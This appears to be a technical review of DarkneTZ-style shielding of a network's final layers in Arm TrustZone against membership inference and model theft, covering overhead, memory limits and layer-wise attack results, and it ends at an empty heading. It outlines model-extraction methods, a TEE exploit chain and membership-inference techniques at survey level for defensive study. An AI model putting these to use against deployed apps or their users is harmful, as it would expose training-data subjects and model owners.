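# Shielding the final layers of a neural network in TrustZone against membership inference, and whether it protects the weights

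## The problem and the argument for hiding the last layers

Final-layer shielding is a method of protecting a neural network that runs on a phone, sensor or other small device. The network's last layer or layers run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the processor whose code and data the main operating system cannot read. The earlier layers run outside it. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, describe such a system for TrustZone, the TEE technology in Arm processors. They chose the last layers because earlier experiments had found that these reveal the most about which records were in the network's training data. They also discuss protecting the model itself, a separate aim that concerns the company that paid for the model rather than the people whose records were used to train it.

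### Why the owner of a phone can read the model

A cloud service keeps its model on its own servers and sends out only answers, but an app that runs a model on the phone has to ship the weights, the numbers that training produced, to every customer. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, an overview of attacks on mobile AI, that attackers can install the app on their own devices and take it apart to steal the weights.

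Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the device. Of these, 41% stored their models without protection. Encryption offered only limited protection, because the processor can only calculate with decrypted weights, so the plaintext is in memory while the app runs. Sun and colleagues got 29 encrypted models to run and copied 18 of them from memory, mostly by capturing the plaintext as the app released that memory.

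Later surveys found much the same. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models, according to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026). More elaborate methods, which go through memory or side channels, often failed on real apps, according to the same review. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,137 model files that Apple ships inside its own operating systems and found plaintext weights in 368 of them.

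A TEE is the obvious remedy. TrustZone divides a device into a normal world, which holds the ordinary operating system and apps, and a secure world. According to Arm's *TrustZone for Cortex-A*, the two are separated in hardware, and software called the secure monitor switches the processor between them. Code in the secure world can reach all of the device's memory, but code in the normal world cannot reach secure memory, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system's kernel. If every layer ran in the secure world and only the predicted class came out, the phone's owner could not read the weights. This arrangement is the whole-model baseline, which *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) treats as the most protection that any split of a model between the two worlds could achieve.

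Device makers set up TrustZone for small jobs such as guarding keys and approving payments. They usually reserve a little secure memory when the device starts and leave the rest to the normal world. The development board that Mo and colleagues used has 16 MiB of secure memory, while ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, takes up 87 MB. Software can work around the limit by loading a model in slices, but the secure world usually has no access to the graphics chip or the neural accelerator either, so the main processor has to do all the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown for a whole model at up to 50 times. For a language model with eight billion weights, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, measured 30.06 seconds of computation before the first piece of text appeared when the secure world used the processor alone. The same work took 1.94 seconds with the accelerator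 in the normal world.

Recent systems have closed much of this gap. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the secure memory on demand, decrypts later weights while earlier ones are in use, and lets the two worlds take turns on the accelerator. The whole language model runs in TrustZone, and the first piece of text takes on average 5 to 28% longer to appear than in the normal world, depending on the model and the task. This requires rewriting system software that an app developer does not control. In 2020 no such system existed, and splitting the network looked like the practical way to get some protection.

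### One small classifier, layer by layer

A photo app might sort pictures into 100 classes with AlexNet, one of the networks in the DarkneTZ experiments. Mo and colleagues use a version trained on CIFAR-100, a public collection of 50,000 colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and enters the network as 3,072 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colours.

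A layer takes the numbers that the previous layer put out, multiplies them by its weights, adds a second set of numbers called biases, and applies a simple function to the result:

$$a^l = f(W^l a^{l-1} + b^l)$$

Here $W^l$ and $b^l$ are the weights and biases of layer $l$, and $a^l$ is its activation, the vector of numbers that it outputs for a given photograph. In AlexNet the function $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first five layers are convolutional, which means that their weights form small filters that slide across the picture. Then comes the final linear layer, which skips $f$ and produces one number $z_k$ for each class. The softmax turns these 100 numbers into confidence scores, which are all positive and add up to 1:

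$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest score is the prediction.

The final linear layer is much smaller than the five convolutional layers combined. If the fifth layer outputs one number for each of its 256 filters, the final layer has 100 × 256 weights and 100 biases. These 25,700 parameters fit into about 100 kilobytes. The convolutional layers have about 2.5 million parameters in total.

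Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a classifier the usual choice is $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. If AlexNet gives the correct class a score of 0.98, the loss is 0.02, and at a score of 0.5 it is 0.69. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight: how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient,

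$$W^l \leftarrow W^l - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial W^l},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and it goes through the training photographs many times. The calculation starts from the confidence scores and works backwards through the network, so the gradients of even the first layer depend on what comes out of the last.

### Two attacks and three kinds of access

After enough rounds of training, AlexNet classifies the photographs it was trained on much more accurately than new ones. In the DarkneTZ experiments, it classifies 97.0% of the training photographs correctly but only 43.9% of the test photographs. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a record the attacker already has, such as a photograph, was in the training set. In the simplest form, the attacker runs the record through the network and answers "member" if the loss is low.

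Revealing which images were in CIFAR-100's training set harms nobody, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues point to models trained on health records or personal photographs, where whether someone's data was used for training can itself be private. If a hospital trains a classifier on pictures from its melanoma patients, anyone who can show that a particular person's picture was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

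In model stealing, the attacker instead wants the weights or a surrogate model, which is a copy that does the same task about as well. The surrogate is built from whatever weights are exposed, public models and the answers to queries. Stealing a model saves the licence fee, which Sun and colleagues quote as $50,000 to $200,000 a year for offline use of one vendor's face-recognition software. A stolen model can also be used to practise attacks. Sun and colleagues found 81 apps that shared one model for "liveness detection", the check that a real person is in front of the camera, and an attacker with a copy could work out how to fool it in all of them.

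NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists membership inference and model theft separately in its taxonomy, though it counts both as attacks on privacy. Tsiatsikas and colleagues separate them further by classifying model theft under intellectual property. A defence can succeed against one and fail against the other. Someone who copies AlexNet's weights may not care whose photographs trained it, and finding out whether a particular photograph was used doesn't require a working copy of the model.

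How far either attack gets depends on what the attacker can see.

- With white-box access they can read the weights and run the network layer by layer. For any photograph whose correct class they know, they can compute every activation, the loss and all the gradients.
- With black-box access they can submit photographs and see only what comes out, which in many studies means all 100 confidence scores. An attacker in this position may train a similar network of their own, whose members they know, to learn how the scores of members and non-members differ.
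- Label-only output is the narrowest form of black-box access. The app returns "fox" and no scores.

Zhang and colleagues treat the third as the realistic case for a protected model. They checked 24 popular Android apps, three for each of eight common tasks, and all of them showed the user only the predicted class. In an ordinary app this protects nothing, because the phone's owner can still read the scores from memory, but it matters once the softmax runs in the secure world.

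Under final-layer shielding, the attacker has white-box access to the layers that stay in the normal world. In the example, they can read all the weights of the five convolutional layers and, for any photograph they try, the activation that the fifth layer passes to the secure world. For the final layer, they see only the output. DarkneTZ lets the model's provider decide how much this output contains, from the top class alone to a full list of scores.

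### The threat model and the four premises

Mo and colleagues assume an attacker with full control of the normal world. The attacker may be malicious software, a compromised operating system, or the phone's legitimate user. They trust only the TEE, and trust it completely, so they exclude attacks that break into the secure world. They also assume that the provider trained the model on private data elsewhere, kept the training secure, and delivered the sensitive layers to the device in secret.

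This reverses the usual arrangement in the cloud, where a TEE protects the customer's input from the server's operator. Mo and colleagues cite one such design, by Gu and colleagues, which shields the *first* layers because the activations there still resemble the customer's picture. On a phone, the input already belongs to the user, so there is no point in hiding it from them. The secrets are the provider's, and Mo and colleagues look for them in the last layers.

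Their case for hiding the last layers comes down to four premises:

1. TrustZone can run the last layers, and keep them secret, at small cost.
2. The last layers leak the most about membership.
3. Hiding the last layers stops membership inference.
4. The same split protects the model itself.

The final layer's size alone makes the claim of low overhead plausible. AlexNet's final linear layer would take up less than a hundredth of the 16 MiB of secure memory on the test board, and Mo and colleagues report that predictions take about 3% more processor time when they shield only the end of the network. Low overhead is harder to achieve with larger models, or when more than one layer must be shielded.

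The argument for hiding the last layers is that they leak the most. The early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and colours, which the network would learn to detect from almost any set of photographs. The later layers are more specific to the task and, according to this argument, to the particular training examples. Mo and colleagues also rely on attack experiments by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, who found the strongest signs of membership in the final output.

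Hiding those layers might not stop the attack, because the convolutional layers could leak less than the final one and still leak enough. But the attacker also needs the hidden layers to make full use of the others. Without the final weights, they cannot compute the confidence scores, which they need to compute the loss and then the gradients for any layer, including the five they can read. This leaves them with only activations. Mo and colleagues report that their attack dropped to the level of guessing. The argument holds while the phone only makes predictions. DarkneTZ also allows the phone to fine-tune the model (train it further), and then the secure world has to send gradients back to the normal world.

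Of the claims in the original work, the claim to protect the model itself has the least support. Mo and colleagues put "model privacy" in their title and write that protection on such devices preserves the privacy of both the model and its training data, but they tested only membership inference attacks. Later reviews classify the system, DarkneTZ, differently. Huang and colleagues list it as a defence against model stealing. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list it as a defence against membership inference and the leakage of intermediate features, but not against theft, which they say several other split designs prevent.

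A simple argument for the claim is that a classifier cannot classify without its final layer, so anyone who copies the exposed layers has an incomplete model. In the AlexNet example, though, the thief would have about 99% of the weights and lack 25,700 parameters. Whether the split protects the model depends on how hard those parameters are to replace.

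## How DarkneTZ runs the last layers in TrustZone, and at what cost

DarkneTZ splits the network between two programs. The client application, an ordinary app in the normal world, runs the exposed layers. The trusted application holds the hidden layers in the secure world, where it runs on OP-TEE, a small open-source operating system for TrustZone. Mo and colleagues built DarkneTZ on Darknet, a neural-network library, because Darknet depends on little other software and so fits into little secure memory.

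### From encrypted file to prediction

The hidden layers must first reach the phone secretly. Mo and colleagues expect the manufacturer to install them or the provider to send them over the air. For over-the-air delivery, they suggest SIGMA, an established protocol for agreeing on a secret key, with remote attestation, in which the phone proves to the server that its secure world is running the expected software. They present this as a possible extension, and their measurements do not include delivery.

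The phone keeps the protected layers in ordinary storage as a file encrypted with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering, using a 128-bit key. Before the first prediction, the client application loads the unprotected weights into normal memory and passes the encrypted file to the trusted application. The trusted application decrypts the file with a key from the TEE's secure storage and keeps the result in secure memory. The code that Mo and colleagues released has this encryption switched off because they meant that version for simulation.

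Suppose the network has $N$ layers with weights and the provider splits it after layer $l$. The photograph is the input $a^0$. The client application computes the activations of layers 1 to $l$ with the layer formula given earlier and copies $a^l$ into a buffer in shared memory, which both worlds can read. It then calls the trusted application, which picks up $a^l$, continues in the same way up to layer $N-1$, and finishes with the final linear layer and the softmax:

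$$z = W^N a^{N-1} + b^N, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z)$$

In the AlexNet example, $N$ is 6 and $l$ is 5. The secure world receives an activation of 256 numbers, or 1,024 bytes, and computes only one matrix multiplication and the softmax.

The trusted application then reduces the scores to what the provider has chosen to reveal and returns only that through shared memory. In the released code, the app receives 100% for the top class and 0% for the others, which is label-only output formatted as a list of scores.

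### What the attacker can still read

An attacker who controls the normal world can read everything up to and including $a^l$, as well as the answer that comes back. Encrypting $a^l$ on its way to the secure world would not hide it, since the attacker can compute it from the exposed weights. If TrustZone works as intended, the attacker cannot read the hidden weights, the numbers $z$, the confidence scores or the loss.

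An attacker can still learn the types and sizes of the shielded layers, because the client application in the released code prints them in a list of all layers. For AlexNet, the attacker would know the exact size of the missing layer. The attacker can also put any 256 numbers in the buffer, including ones that might reveal something about the hidden layer, because the trusted application cannot check whether they came from a photograph. Mo and colleagues describe no limit on such queries.

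All of this assumes that the final linear layer is in the secure world. In their performance tests, Mo and colleagues count the softmax and the loss calculation together as "the last layer", which has no weights. If the provider shields only this layer, AlexNet's final linear layer runs in the normal world. The attacker can then read every weight in the model, along with the 100 numbers $z$ passed to the secure world. The softmax is a public formula with no secret parameters, so the attacker can compute the confidence scores from $z$. The provider has to shield the final linear layer as well to keep either the scores or any weights from someone who controls the phone.

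Fine-tuning sends more information out of the secure world. The client application supplies the correct class $y$, the trusted application computes the loss $L$, and a gradient comes back so that the client application can update its own layers. If only the final linear layer and the softmax are hidden, this gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a^l} = (W^N)^\top (p - e_y),$$

where $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The loss stays in the secure world, but the gradient depends on both the hidden weights and the hidden scores, and it is close to zero whenever the network is almost certain of the right answer. At the end, the trusted application encrypts its updated layers and hands them back for storage.

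### Processor time on the test board

Mo and colleagues ran their tests on a HiKey 960, a development board with eight processor cores and 4 GB of ordinary memory. To keep heat from affecting the results, they slowed the four faster cores from 2,362 to 903 MHz and let the board cool for two minutes in each trial. Each result comes from 20 trials.

Mo and colleagues ran their main tests on AlexNet and VGG-7, which has seven convolutional layers and a final linear layer. They tested both networks on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet Tiny, which has slightly larger photographs in 200 classes. Starting with the softmax, they moved layers into the secure world until no more would fit. The largest configurations included two of AlexNet's five convolutional layers and three of VGG-7's seven.

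| Part of the network in the secure world | Processor time for a one-off prediction | Processor time for training |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax and loss | about 3% more | almost no change |
| As many layers as fit | up to 10 times as much | up to about 10% more |

In the abstract, Mo and colleagues report an overhead of 3% for hiding a single layer and "up to 10%" for using the whole TEE. The 10% comes from the training tests. When a phone makes a prediction using the full TEE, the overhead is up to tenfold, which they report only in the body of the paper.

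Mo and colleagues attribute this to each test making one prediction and then stopping, so the measured time included loading the TEE's libraries, creating the trusted application and allocating secure memory for the first time. For VGG-7, processor time rose from about 0.1 to about 0.6 seconds, mostly in kernel time, which includes work in the secure world. They report that further predictions with the same loaded model had no additional overhead, and they recommend starting the trusted application in advance.

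Start-up probably accounts for much of the overhead, but that part must depend on which layers are shielded, because otherwise shielding only the softmax would have added just as much. The significant increases came when convolutional layers moved into the secure world, and Mo and colleagues suggest that the trusted application needs extra operations, such as allocating memory, for every layer with weights. The training results fit this explanation, because training loads the layers once and then runs many steps. But they support it only weakly, because a training step involves more arithmetic than a prediction, so the same overhead would be a smaller share of the total anyway.

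An app that makes many predictions could avoid most of the tenfold overhead by keeping the trusted application loaded, but this would occupy secure memory the whole time. The configuration that matters most here puts the final linear layer and the softmax in TrustZone, and Mo and colleagues report no significant increase in overhead from moving the linear layer in.

DarkneTZ was also tested on six larger networks, ranging from 4 to 159 MB and trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Processor time, memory use and power consumption all rose by less than 2%, but the secure world again held only the loss and the softmax or pooling layer, none of which has weights. Processor time also excludes time spent waiting for storage, so it may understate the delay users notice.

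### How much memory the last layer needs

The HiKey board has 16 MiB of secure memory. OP-TEE needs 2 MiB, which leaves 14 MiB for the trusted application. The released code reserves 10 MiB of this for data and 1 MiB for the program's stack. Mo and colleagues measured a total of 11,408 KiB regardless of how many layers they shielded, because OP-TEE sets the memory aside at the start.

A final layer for 1,000 classes is much larger than AlexNet's layer for 100. If it receives 1,024 numbers from the layer before, it has

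$$1{,}024 \times 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}025{,}000$$

weights and biases. At four bytes each, they need 4.1 million bytes, or 3.9 MiB. This matches the roughly 4 MiB that Mo and colleagues report for a 1,000-class output layer. They also tried a board with only 5 MiB of secure memory, the Grapeboard, and there such a layer takes up most of the space.

ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its final layer, whose weights take up 7.8 MiB. They fit in the trusted application's memory on the HiKey board if the device only makes predictions. Fine-tuning also requires storing a gradient for every weight, which brings the total to 15.6 MiB, more than the trusted application can have. Mo and colleagues suggest compressing the layers, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. Using one byte per weight instead of four would shrink ResNet-50's final layer to about 2 MiB.

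The number of layers that fit in secure memory varies by board. *SelTZ* (2024) compares DarkneTZ with a newer design on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer. Only the last four layers of AlexNet fit in secure memory, and only the last two of ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The four AlexNet layers used 7.46 MB. The newer design splits the weights within a layer between the normal and secure worlds. Each world multiplies the input by its share of the weights, and the secure world adds the results. With this method, AlexNet needed 2.80 MB of secure memory, and with a tenth of the weights shielded, its running time fell from 14.16 to 8.86 seconds.

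### Loading one layer at a time

Another way around the memory limit is to keep the entire network encrypted and bring in a layer only when its turn comes. VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Deep Learning*, estimated what this would cost for LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. On a Raspberry Pi 3, they measured 75.1 microseconds for a switch between the worlds and 163.7 nanoseconds for decrypting a block of data. LeNet has 11 layers, so a prediction needs 22 switches, and its files contain 191,790 bytes. The estimate for the added time is

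$$22 \times 75.1\ \mu\text{s} + 191{,}790 \times 163.7\ \text{ns} \approx 33\ \text{ms},$$

about four times the 8.23 milliseconds that the prediction takes in the normal world.

Nearly all of this overhead is decryption, and the calculation multiplies the decryption time per block by the number of bytes. If a block is 16 bytes, as in AES, decryption takes about 2 milliseconds and the total overhead is less than half of the original running time. The switches alone add 1.7 milliseconds. A fixed split like DarkneTZ's switches only once in each direction, which helps explain why its overhead can be so low.

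Liu, Chen and colleagues at Northwestern University measured the overhead instead of estimating it in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE* (2023). They also used a Raspberry Pi 3, training a three-layer network with about 53,000 parameters on 3,000 handwritten digits. They made ten passes through the data, in batches of 100 or 50.

| Where and how the network ran | Batches of 100 | Batches of 50 |
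|---|---|---|
| Normal world, all layers loaded | 352 s | 366 s |
| Secure world, all layers loaded | 400 s | 405 s |
| Secure world, two layers at a time | 8,410 s | 12,629 s |
| Secure world, one layer at a time | 5,972 s | 8,947 s |

Running the whole network in the secure world made training 11 to 13% slower. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is a power-saving setting that lowers the processor's speed. Swapping layers in and out made training 15 to 31 times slower than keeping all of them in the secure world. Part of this slowdown comes from the program itself. The version with two layers at a time was the slowest because it moved layers that it could have left in place.

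The swapping raised peak memory use, which determines whether a network fits. In batches of 100, the average fell from 2.69 to 1.67 MB, but the maximum rose from 3.25 to 4.51 MB because each transfer needs a buffer at least as large as the layer.

These results are weak evidence against DarkneTZ, which loads the layers it protects into TrustZone once and keeps them there. They do show why Mo and colleagues could not simply protect the whole network by swapping layers in and out. Training is the worst case for swapping because the program has to write each layer back after changing it, and Liu and colleagues found that writing was much slower than reading. Prediction avoids this step because it leaves the weights unchanged.

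### How well TrustZone keeps the layers secret

Everything so far assumes that the attacker cannot read secure memory. TrustZone enforces this by tagging every memory request with a bit that shows which world it came from. A separate component, the address space controller, divides the memory between the worlds and blocks requests from the wrong world. The Raspberry Pi 3 can run OP-TEE but lacks this component, as VanNostrand and colleagues point out. It also has no secure place for the keys that sign trusted applications. The measurements by Liu and colleagues are therefore useful for judging speed, but a network on that board would not be safe from the board's owner.

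On hardware that has these components, an attacker might still use a side channel, which means inferring information from how a program runs, such as how long it takes or which parts of the processor's cache it uses, without reading its memory. Mo and colleagues trust the TEE completely. VanNostrand and colleagues explicitly exclude side channels and physical attacks on the hardware, but they call side channels an important open problem. They consider programs whose memory accesses don't depend on secret data the most promising defence.

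A plain matrix multiplication in the final layer goes through all the weights in the same order for every photograph, so its timing should reveal the layer's size but little about the values. The key that decrypts the layer may be easier to get. Some AES software looks up table entries at positions that depend on the key, which leaves traces in the cache. A security notice from March 2026, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0115* (2026), describes a possible side-channel leak of a key from Android's TEE to an attacker with physical access. The notice doesn't identify the key, so it isn't evidence that someone could decrypt a neural network this way.

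Ordinary programming errors have been a bigger problem. Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems*, collected 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018. Of these, 124 were entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and 53 of those were critical, all but one in Qualcomm's TEE. They caution that this may reflect more diligent reporting at Qualcomm rather than worse software. OP-TEE had three entries, none rated higher than medium.

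They also describe how Gal Beniamini, a security researcher, took over Qualcomm's TEE from an ordinary Android app:

1. A flaw in Android's media service gave the app access to the driver that passes requests to the secure world.
2. Through this driver, the app sent malformed input to Widevine, a trusted application that protects films from copying, and took control of it.
3. From inside Widevine, the attack used a missing check in the TEE's operating system to write to that system's memory and take it over.

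Mo and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls the normal world and can therefore skip the first step. *ReZone* (2022) points out that the secure world's operating system usually has unrestricted access to all memory in both worlds. An attacker who takes it over, through Widevine or any other trusted application, can read the protected layers even if DarkneTZ's own code has no errors.

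These systems also lacked defences that would have made attacks harder. Beniamini (2017), writing for Google's Project Zero, found that the TEEs from Qualcomm and Trustonic lagged behind modern operating systems in their defences. Cerdeira and colleagues found that most of the TEEs they examined lacked a working version of address randomisation, a standard defence that makes it hard for an attacker to predict where things are in memory. Keysight's *Breaking TEE Security Part 1* (2021) introduces a series on vulnerabilities in a later TEE, that of Samsung's Galaxy S10, and ways to exploit them. Samsung fixed these vulnerabilities at the end of 2019.

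A flaw in OP-TEE became public in April 2026. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33317* (2026), it affects versions 3.13.0 to 4.10.0 and has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. Missing checks in a trusted application for cryptographic keys let an attacker read memory that the application should not reveal and, under some conditions, write to it. This does not give the attacker control of OP-TEE as a whole, so the flaw alone would not expose DarkneTZ's layers. But Beniamini's attack also entered the secure world through a single faulty trusted application.

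Arntz (2026), in *This Android vulnerability can break your lock screen in under 60 seconds*, reports a more serious attack from March 2026 on phones with certain MediaTek chips and Trustonic's TEE, reportedly about one in four Android phones. Researchers connected a phone to a laptop over USB and extracted the root keys for its disk encryption before Android had fully started. In less than a minute, they recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and copied the recovery phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets. Whether the same attack would decrypt a hidden layer depends on how the phone derives that layer's key.

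### Why one broken phone is enough

The MediaTek attack endangers ordinary users mainly if their phones are lost or stolen. Arntz advises readers to install the update and keep an eye on their phones. This advice doesn't protect a model's provider, because the attacker may be the phone's owner, who can decline the update. An attacker who wants the shielded layers of a popular app's neural network can also buy a cheap phone with a known flaw and install the app on it.

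A stolen PIN opens one phone, but the hidden layers are the same on every phone that runs the app. Suppose a million people install it and each has a chance of only 1 in 100,000 of extracting the layers, independently of the others. The probability that nobody succeeds is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-10},$$

or about 1 in 22,000. Real attackers do not act independently, and a single flaw can expose millions of phones at once, but the number of phones works against the provider either way.

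Once one attacker has extracted the final layer, others can use it without repeating the attack. Anyone with the app already has AlexNet's other five layers, so a small file containing the final layer completes the model. The file also gives them full white-box access for membership inference, so people whose photographs were in the training set lose their protection too. A later security update fixes the flaw but doesn't remove copies of the file. The provider could train a new final layer, but the old model would still work.

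VanNostrand and colleagues recommend a different encryption key for every combination of device and model, so that an attacker who obtains one key cannot use it to decrypt files on another phone or a second model on the same phone. Separate keys do not protect a model the attacker has already decrypted, because every customer's file contains the same weights.

Remote attestation can help earlier, by letting the provider refuse to send the hidden layers to phones with outdated or altered software. In the MediaTek case, a strict provider would have had to refuse many owners of cheaper phones until their manufacturers delivered the update, which Arntz notes can take from days to forever. Attestation also cannot screen out phones with a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

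## Whether the last layers reveal the most about the training data

Even if TrustZone works as intended and nobody can read what is inside it, hiding the last layers protects the training records only if those layers are the ones that reveal them. Mo and colleagues took this assumption from earlier attack experiments, and later experiments partly support it. But an attacker can use only numbers they can compute, and most of those depend on the final layer even when they describe an earlier one.

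### Why later layers should reveal more

The usual explanation is that early layers learn general features, such as edges, which hardly change if a single photograph is added or removed. Later layers combine these into features that separate the 100 classes, and some of those may help only with particular training photographs. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) adds that later layers have more parameters and so more room to store details of the training set. This second explanation does not fit AlexNet's final layer, which has only about 1% of the weights.

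Leino and Fredrikson (2019) give an example of such a detail in *Stolen Memories*. They trained a network to recognise faces, and one training photograph of Tony Blair had a distinctive pink background. They then traced which parts of a picture most influenced the answer "Tony Blair". The face had the most influence in photographs the network had not seen before, but the pink background did in the training photograph. An attacker who notices this has evidence that the photograph was in the training set. The confidence scores alone would not show the network's reliance on the background, because another network could reach the same scores from the face.

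The loss is a more direct sign. Training lowers it on the members again and again, while on other records it falls only as far as the network has learned something general. The same holds for the gradients, which training pushes towards zero on the members. For AlexNet's final layer, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^N} = (p - e_y)\,(a^{N-1})^\top,$$

where $p - e_y$ is again the difference between the confidence scores and the correct answer. If the network gives the correct class a score of 0.98, the entry for that class in $p - e_y$ is −0.02. At a score of 0.5 it is −0.5. For activations of similar size, the gradient is about 25 times smaller in the first case, provided the rest of the score is divided among the other classes in the same proportions. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen in a network trained on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records. The last layer's gradients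 shrank over the course of training for members but not for non-members.

### The attack by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr

The attack is itself a neural network that learns to tell members from non-members. For each record, the attacker takes four steps:

1. They run the record through the target network and save every layer's activation, the confidence scores and the loss.
2. They work backwards from the loss to get the gradient for each layer's weights.
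3. They pass each of these items, and the correct class, through its own small network.
4. They join the results and feed them into one more network, which returns the estimated probability that the record is a member.

The attacker trains all these small networks together on records whose membership they already know, then applies them to other records. Because each layer has its own input, the attacker can also run the attack on a single layer's activation or gradients, and so compare layers.

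Nasr and colleagues made that comparison on AlexNet and CIFAR-100, as in the earlier example, using a publicly available network that someone else had trained. Their attacker knew 25,000 of the 50,000 training photographs and 5,000 photographs outside the training set. They tested the attack on 5,000 other members and 5,000 other non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Layer of AlexNet | Attack using its output | Attack using its gradients |
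|---|---|---|
| Final linear layer | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Third convolutional layer | not reported | 72.6% |

The accuracy falls steadily from the last layer backwards, as the explanation predicts, but it does not fall far. With 10,000 test records, the standard error of an accuracy near 74% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.4 \text{ percentage points},$$

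so the half-point gap between the final layer and the fifth convolutional layer could be mostly chance. The 2.5 points between the final layer's gradients and the third convolutional layer's are harder to dismiss. All the figures may be slightly too high, because Nasr and colleagues trained each attack for 100 rounds and kept the version that did best on the test records.

Using several layers at once hardly improved the attack, which reached 75.18% with the outputs and gradients of all layers. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the last layer's output already contains the membership information in the earlier outputs.

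An attacker who knows half the training set is unusually well informed. An attacker without this knowledge can train similar networks, called shadow models, on their own records and learn from those. This works for confidence scores, since the score for "fox" means the same thing in every network, but it works less well for activations inside the network. Leino and Fredrikson explain that two networks may learn similar features but place them in different positions, so the 17th number in a layer's activation can mean one thing in the shadow model and something else in the target.

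In *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, Cretu (2023) found that a mismatch between the shadow models and the target model badly weakens attacks that use activations, but only sometimes affects those that use gradients. Rearranging the shadow models to match the target restored much of the performance that the activation attacks had lost. This matters for final-layer shielding, which leaves the attacker with only activations.

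### The final layer as the way in

The table seems to suggest that a defence would have to hide much more than the final layer, since the gradients of the third convolutional layer give members away almost as well. But those gradients also depend on the hidden scores, through an error signal $\delta$ that passes back from layer to layer:

$$\delta^N = p - e_y, \qquad \delta^l = (W^{l+1})^\top \delta^{l+1} \odot f'(W^l a^{l-1} + b^l), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W^l} = \delta^l\,(a^{l-1})^\top$$

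The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and $f'$ is 1 where the layer's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a convolutional layer, the same weights apply at many positions in the picture, so the gradient sums the contributions from all of them. For a given photograph, everything in these formulas is fixed except $p - e_y$. Halving that list would halve the gradients in all six layers, and setting it to zero would make them all zero.

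This explains why the gradients of different layers do about equally well. Each contains the same difference between the scores and the correct answer, multiplied by numbers that the attacker could mostly work out from the exposed layers. But the attacker needs the scores to calculate that difference. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) also point out that an attacker can compute the loss for a record in a partly hidden network only if the last layer is exposed.

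Nasr and colleagues attacked a DenseNet, a larger image classifier, that correctly classified 82% of CIFAR-100's test photographs. An attacker who saw only its confidence scores could tell members from non-members with 54.5% accuracy, not much better than guessing. With access to the whole network, including the gradients, the accuracy was 74.3%. The final layer's output therefore revealed little about membership, but the attacker still needed that layer to compute the gradients.

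The attack by Leino and Fredrikson depends on the final layer in another way. It doesn't require any known members. The attacker runs their own records through the target's earlier layers and trains a new final layer on the resulting activations. They then compare the new layer with the real one:

$$\Pr(\text{member}) \approx \sigma\!\left((W^N_y - \tilde W_y)^\top a^{N-1} + b^N_y - \tilde b_y\right)$$

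Here $W^N_y$ and $b^N_y$ are the real final layer's weights and bias for class $y$, $\tilde W_y$ and $\tilde b_y$ are the new layer's, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the real layer gives much more weight to a pink background than a layer trained on other photographs does, pink backgrounds were probably more common in the training set. For earlier layers, Leino and Fredrikson replace the weights with a measure of how strongly each number in the activation influences the network's output, which they calculate through all the later layers. An attacker who cannot read the final layer can still train the new layer but has nothing to compare it with.

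These arguments suggest that hiding the final layer helps mainly because so many attacks need it, regardless of which layers have memorized the training data. But Nasr and colleagues' attack on AlexNet's activations reached 74.1% using only the output of the fifth convolutional layer, half a point less than with the confidence scores. An attacker can still read that output when a provider shields the final linear layer, and the attack requires neither the loss nor the gradients.

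The result is less surprising in light of a basic rule of information theory, the data-processing inequality. AlexNet computes the scores from the fifth layer's activation, which it computes from the fourth layer's, and so on back to the photograph. A fixed calculation cannot add information about whether the photograph was a member, $M$, so

$$I(M; a^1) \ge I(M; a^2) \ge \dots \ge I(M; a^5) \ge I(M; p),$$

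where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Everything that the confidence scores give away is therefore already in the fifth layer's activation, though perhaps in a form that is harder to use. The final layer turns it into 100 scores that anyone can compare with the correct class. An attacker with 25,000 known members can apparently learn to do without that help. Few attackers have so many, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the report by Mo and colleagues that their attack fell to the level of guessing.

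### Attacks on one layer at a time

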